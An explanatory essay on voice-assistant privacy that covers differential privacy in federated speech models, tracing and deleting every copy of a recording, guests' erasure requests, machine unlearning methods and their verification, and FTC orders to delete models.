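Apple's clipping method doesn't transfer well to some newer models. Luque, López and Sant (2026), in *Component-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Multilingual Speech-LLMs*, studied speech recognisers that combine a sound-processing part with a language model. In one, the language model's updates were about ten times larger than the sound part's. Dividing the clipping limit among layers according to their size gave too much of it to the sound part, and the recogniser became much less accurate or failed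 to train at all.

The Telefónica researchers solved this by setting separate limits for the two parts. Their preferred division increased the relative noise by a factor of 4.5 in the sound part, where traces of a voice remain, but by only 2.6% in the language model. However, their noise was about a sixth as strong, relative to the clipping limit, as in Apple's moderate setting, and 30% of the users took part in each round. The results show how to distribute noise, but not that these models can remain accurate with a strong privacy guarantee. The method also assumes a trusted server, so it protects bystanders from outsiders who study the model but not from its maker.

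A maker can also clip gradients without adding noise. *Efficiently Train ASR Models that Memorize Less and Perform Better* (2024) reports that one form of clipping reduced memorisation with almost no extra compute and also lowered word error rates. This is worth trying, as long as the maker doesn't advertise the result as differential privacy.

None of these techniques makes an unauthorised recording lawful. Federated learning can leave a guest's words on the host's phone for two months, and the host may be able to play them. Differential privacy limits what outsiders can learn from the model, but the maker has still used the guest's speech without asking. Setting epsilon to 2 does not address the objection of a guest who does not want to help a company build a product.

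### Deleting every copy

Suppose the maker learns that a false wake recorded two guests talking about a divorce. By then it may have several copies, and deletion has to reach all of them:

| What the maker may hold | What deletion has to include |
|---|---|
| Audio | Copies on the server and in the device's own storage |
| Transcripts | Automatic and corrected versions, and any text sent to app developers |
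| Labels | Reviewers' notes, including those held by outside contractors |
| Altered copies | Versions with added noise, numerical features and voiceprints |
| Backups | An expiry date, and a fresh deletion if anyone restores the backup |
| Models | A list of every model trained on the clip |

The maker should give each recording an identifier as soon as it arrives and attach the same identifier to everything made from it. Otherwise the maker may delete the audio but keep the transcript, as the government alleged Amazon did with children's recordings. The maker should also block a recording from training as soon as someone reports it, since erasing every copy could take weeks.

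Changing one file inside a backup can be impractical, so the maker can let old backups expire on a fixed schedule and keep a list of identifiers for deleted data. If it restores a backup, it can use the list to delete that data again before anyone uses the backup. The list should contain only random identifiers, not the names of the people who asked for deletion.

### How a guest could claim a recording

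A guest who uses the European right to erasure still has to identify a recording in someone else's account. Asking for a voice sample or a copy of a passport would make the guest hand over more data than the recording contained.

A deletion code like the one suggested earlier would avoid this. If the speaker generated a random code for each evening, the maker could use it to identify which device and hours to search, without needing a name or a voice. For devices that keep training clips locally, the maker would have to send the deletion instruction to the device.

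A guest who didn't know about the recording won't have a code. The maker could instead accept evidence such as the host's address and the approximate time of the visit. This is weak proof, but it could be enough for a request to remove a clip from training, since a mistake would only lose the maker one clip. The maker could require stronger proof before playing a recording, since playing it to the wrong person could expose a family's private conversation.

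For a weakly supported request, the maker could therefore exclude everything the device recorded during those hours from training, without playing or describing any of it. At the three-hour dinner described earlier, the host spoke to the device twice and there was a small chance of a false wake, so the maker would exclude about two recordings. The maker should send the same reply whether or not it found anything, so that a stranger can't use the form to learn when a family was at home.

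Excluding clips from training would leave them in the host's history. This would protect the host from someone who wants to erase the host's recordings, and it would spare a nanny or abused partner from having to explain why a recording disappeared. A guest who wants the audio erased would still need stronger proof, such as the code.

### Retraining and unlearning

Once a model has been trained on a clip, the maker has three main ways to remove the clip's influence. It can retrain the whole model without the clip, retrain only the part that was trained on it, or change the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the clip.

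Full retraining is the clearest solution because the new model is never trained on the deleted recording. In Liu's experiment, a model retrained without the invented private facts revealed 0.7% of them and answered more of the harmless questions correctly than the original.

To check a retrained model, an auditor needs the list of training files, proof that the deleted clip is not among them, and evidence that the maker did not start from a model trained on it. If last year's model was trained on the clip and the maker trains it further without the clip, the new model may still retain information from the clip.

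Retraining a large model for every guest's deletion request would be too expensive. Liu's version needed much less computing because it left the base model unchanged and retrained only 0.14% of the model's numerical settings. A maker could keep household recordings out of its base model and use them only to train a small add-on. To honour deletion requests, it would discard the add-on and train a new one without the deleted recordings. Sun and colleagues needed about 20 hours on one graphics processor to train a comparable add-on, although they used only 640 recordings.

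**Retraining on split data** requires the developer to plan for deletion before training. In a design that Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021, the developer divides the data into separate groups, trains a model on each and combines the models' answers. If a clip is in one of 20 equal groups, the developer has to retrain only that group's model, which is about 5% of the work. The check is the same as for full retraining, but it also requires proof that the clip was never in another group.

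The savings shrink when deletion requests arrive together. Ten requests from unrelated homes would affect about eight of the 20 groups on average, so the developer would redo 40% of the training. The developer should collect requests and process them on a schedule, such as once a month. It should also keep all of a household's recordings in one group, or one family's request could affect every model. Even then, the nanny's recordings might be in three groups. Each model also learns from less data, and combining many large speech models each time the system is used would be slow.

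**Approximate unlearning** changes the existing model without retraining it from the start. Liu tested four methods on the model with the highest leakage:

| Method | Private facts revealed | Harmless questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 49.4% | 65.3% |
| Retraining without the private facts | 0.7% | 70.4% |
| Training in reverse on the private facts, moderate | 9.7% | 62.1% |
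| Training in reverse on the private facts, strong | 1.0% | 37.0% |
| Subtracting what the model learned from the private facts | 1.2% | 27.7% |
| Teaching the model to prefer refusals | 8.6% | 53.7% |
| Training the model on refusals only | 7.9% | 43.7% |

All four methods removed most of the leakage, but reducing it to nearly zero destroyed much of the model's other knowledge about the same people. The two refusal methods teach the model not to answer, so the private fact may remain in it.

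Training in reverse worked best for Liu, but it failed badly in a test of forgetting individual speakers. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR*, Ok, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a speech recogniser on recordings of 100 people and then tried to remove five of them. A model retrained without the five got about 11% of their words wrong. After reverse training, the error rate for the same people was 99.6%, so a smart speaker using that model would no longer understand someone who had asked to be forgotten. Reverse training also made it easier to detect that the five had been in the training data.

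Ok and colleagues developed a gentler method that disperses the model's internal representation of each person's voice. It lowered the accuracy of a membership test from 60.1% to 52.6%, almost the same as for the retrained model. The error rate for the five people stayed below 10%. The recordings were clean readings by known speakers, so the result may not hold for an unidentified guest in a noisy kitchen.

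This comparison with a retrained model is important because a model can forget too much as well as too little. *QR-Erase* (2026) reports reducing a speech model's accuracy on the data to be forgotten from 94.4% to 15.7%, with much smaller losses elsewhere. A model that had never used the data might have scored higher than 15.7%, and an unusually low score can itself show that someone asked for deletion.

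Many unlearning methods need the rest of the training data to stop the model forgetting too much. Ren, Rammohan and colleagues (2025), in *Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition*, point out that the developer may already have deleted it. The clips Google uses for federated learning, for example, are deleted after 63 days. The method Ren and colleagues propose uses only the data to be forgotten and creates artificial samples to replace the rest, but it doesn't perform quite as well as methods that have the original data. Deleting recordings promptly therefore makes later unlearning harder, but that isn't a good enough reason to keep everyone else's recordings.

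In some products, "unlearning" means filtering the model's output. *Inference-Time Target Speaker Unlearning in LLM-Based Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes a system that leaves a chosen person's words out of its transcripts, using a sample of their voice to recognise them. This could be useful as a filter, but it doesn't remove the person's old recordings from the model's training, and it requires a new recording of someone who wanted to be recorded less.

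### Checking that a model has forgotten

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey, divides checks on whether a model has forgotten data into tests of its behaviour and examinations of its internal settings. Outsiders can usually test only behaviour. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) concludes that no existing check is both accurate and widely applicable. A model's answers can look right even if nothing inside it has changed, for example because its maker blocks questions about the deleted data.

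Membership tests are too weak to establish whether a particular guest's recording was used in training. When set to wrongly flag 5% of unused recordings, Sun and colleagues' method flagged only about 10% of those used in training, even on the model where it worked best. If a guest initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the maker used a clip, a positive result would raise that to about two in three, and a negative result would hardly change it.

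With the original training questions and answers, the same method found up to 44% of the recordings used in training, and a positive result would raise the probability that a recording was used to about 90%. Regulators should therefore ask for training records as well as access to the model.

A maker can also test its deletion process with planted recordings. *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (2023) used sped-up utterances to measure what large speech recognisers memorised. A maker could add similar clips from paid volunteers to its training data and confirm that they are detectable in the trained model. The volunteers would then request deletion the same way a guest would, and the maker would check again. If the clips are still detectable, real recordings that people asked it to delete probably are too. If they are not, the test at least shows that the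 requests reached the right systems.

### Orders to delete models

The FTC's settlement with Everalbum in 2021 was an early order to delete models as well as data. Everalbum ran Ever, a photo-storage app, and had used customers' photos to develop face-recognition technology. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. The order required Everalbum to delete those photos, along with any face-recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos and videos.

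Many of the faces presumably belonged to friends and relatives who had never used the app. The order focused on users' consent, but deleting the models helped everyone in the photos. Nobody had to identify those people first, which is a major advantage over individual deletion requests.

In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to delete algorithms built with data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without parental consent. The FTC also alleged that Ring, Amazon's home camera company, had let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos and had used videos to train algorithms without consent. In a 2023 settlement, Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete models and other products derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully.

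Unlike the Ring settlement, the Alexa settlement that the FTC announced the same day let Amazon keep models it had trained before deleting children's data. One possible reason is that the Alexa complaint was mainly about keeping recordings too long, while Ring allegedly had no permission to use the videos for training. If regulators follow that distinction, they may treat recordings from false wakes more like the Ring videos, because the people recorded never agreed to any use.

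These were settlements, so they don't establish that a court would order a company to destroy a large speech model over a small share of false wakes. In its 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB stated that European authorities can order a company to erase unlawfully used data or, if necessary, the model itself.

If household recordings went only into a separate add-on, a maker facing such an order could remove the add-on and keep the base model. Without records of which clips went into each version, the maker would struggle to prove that any of its models were free of the recordings.
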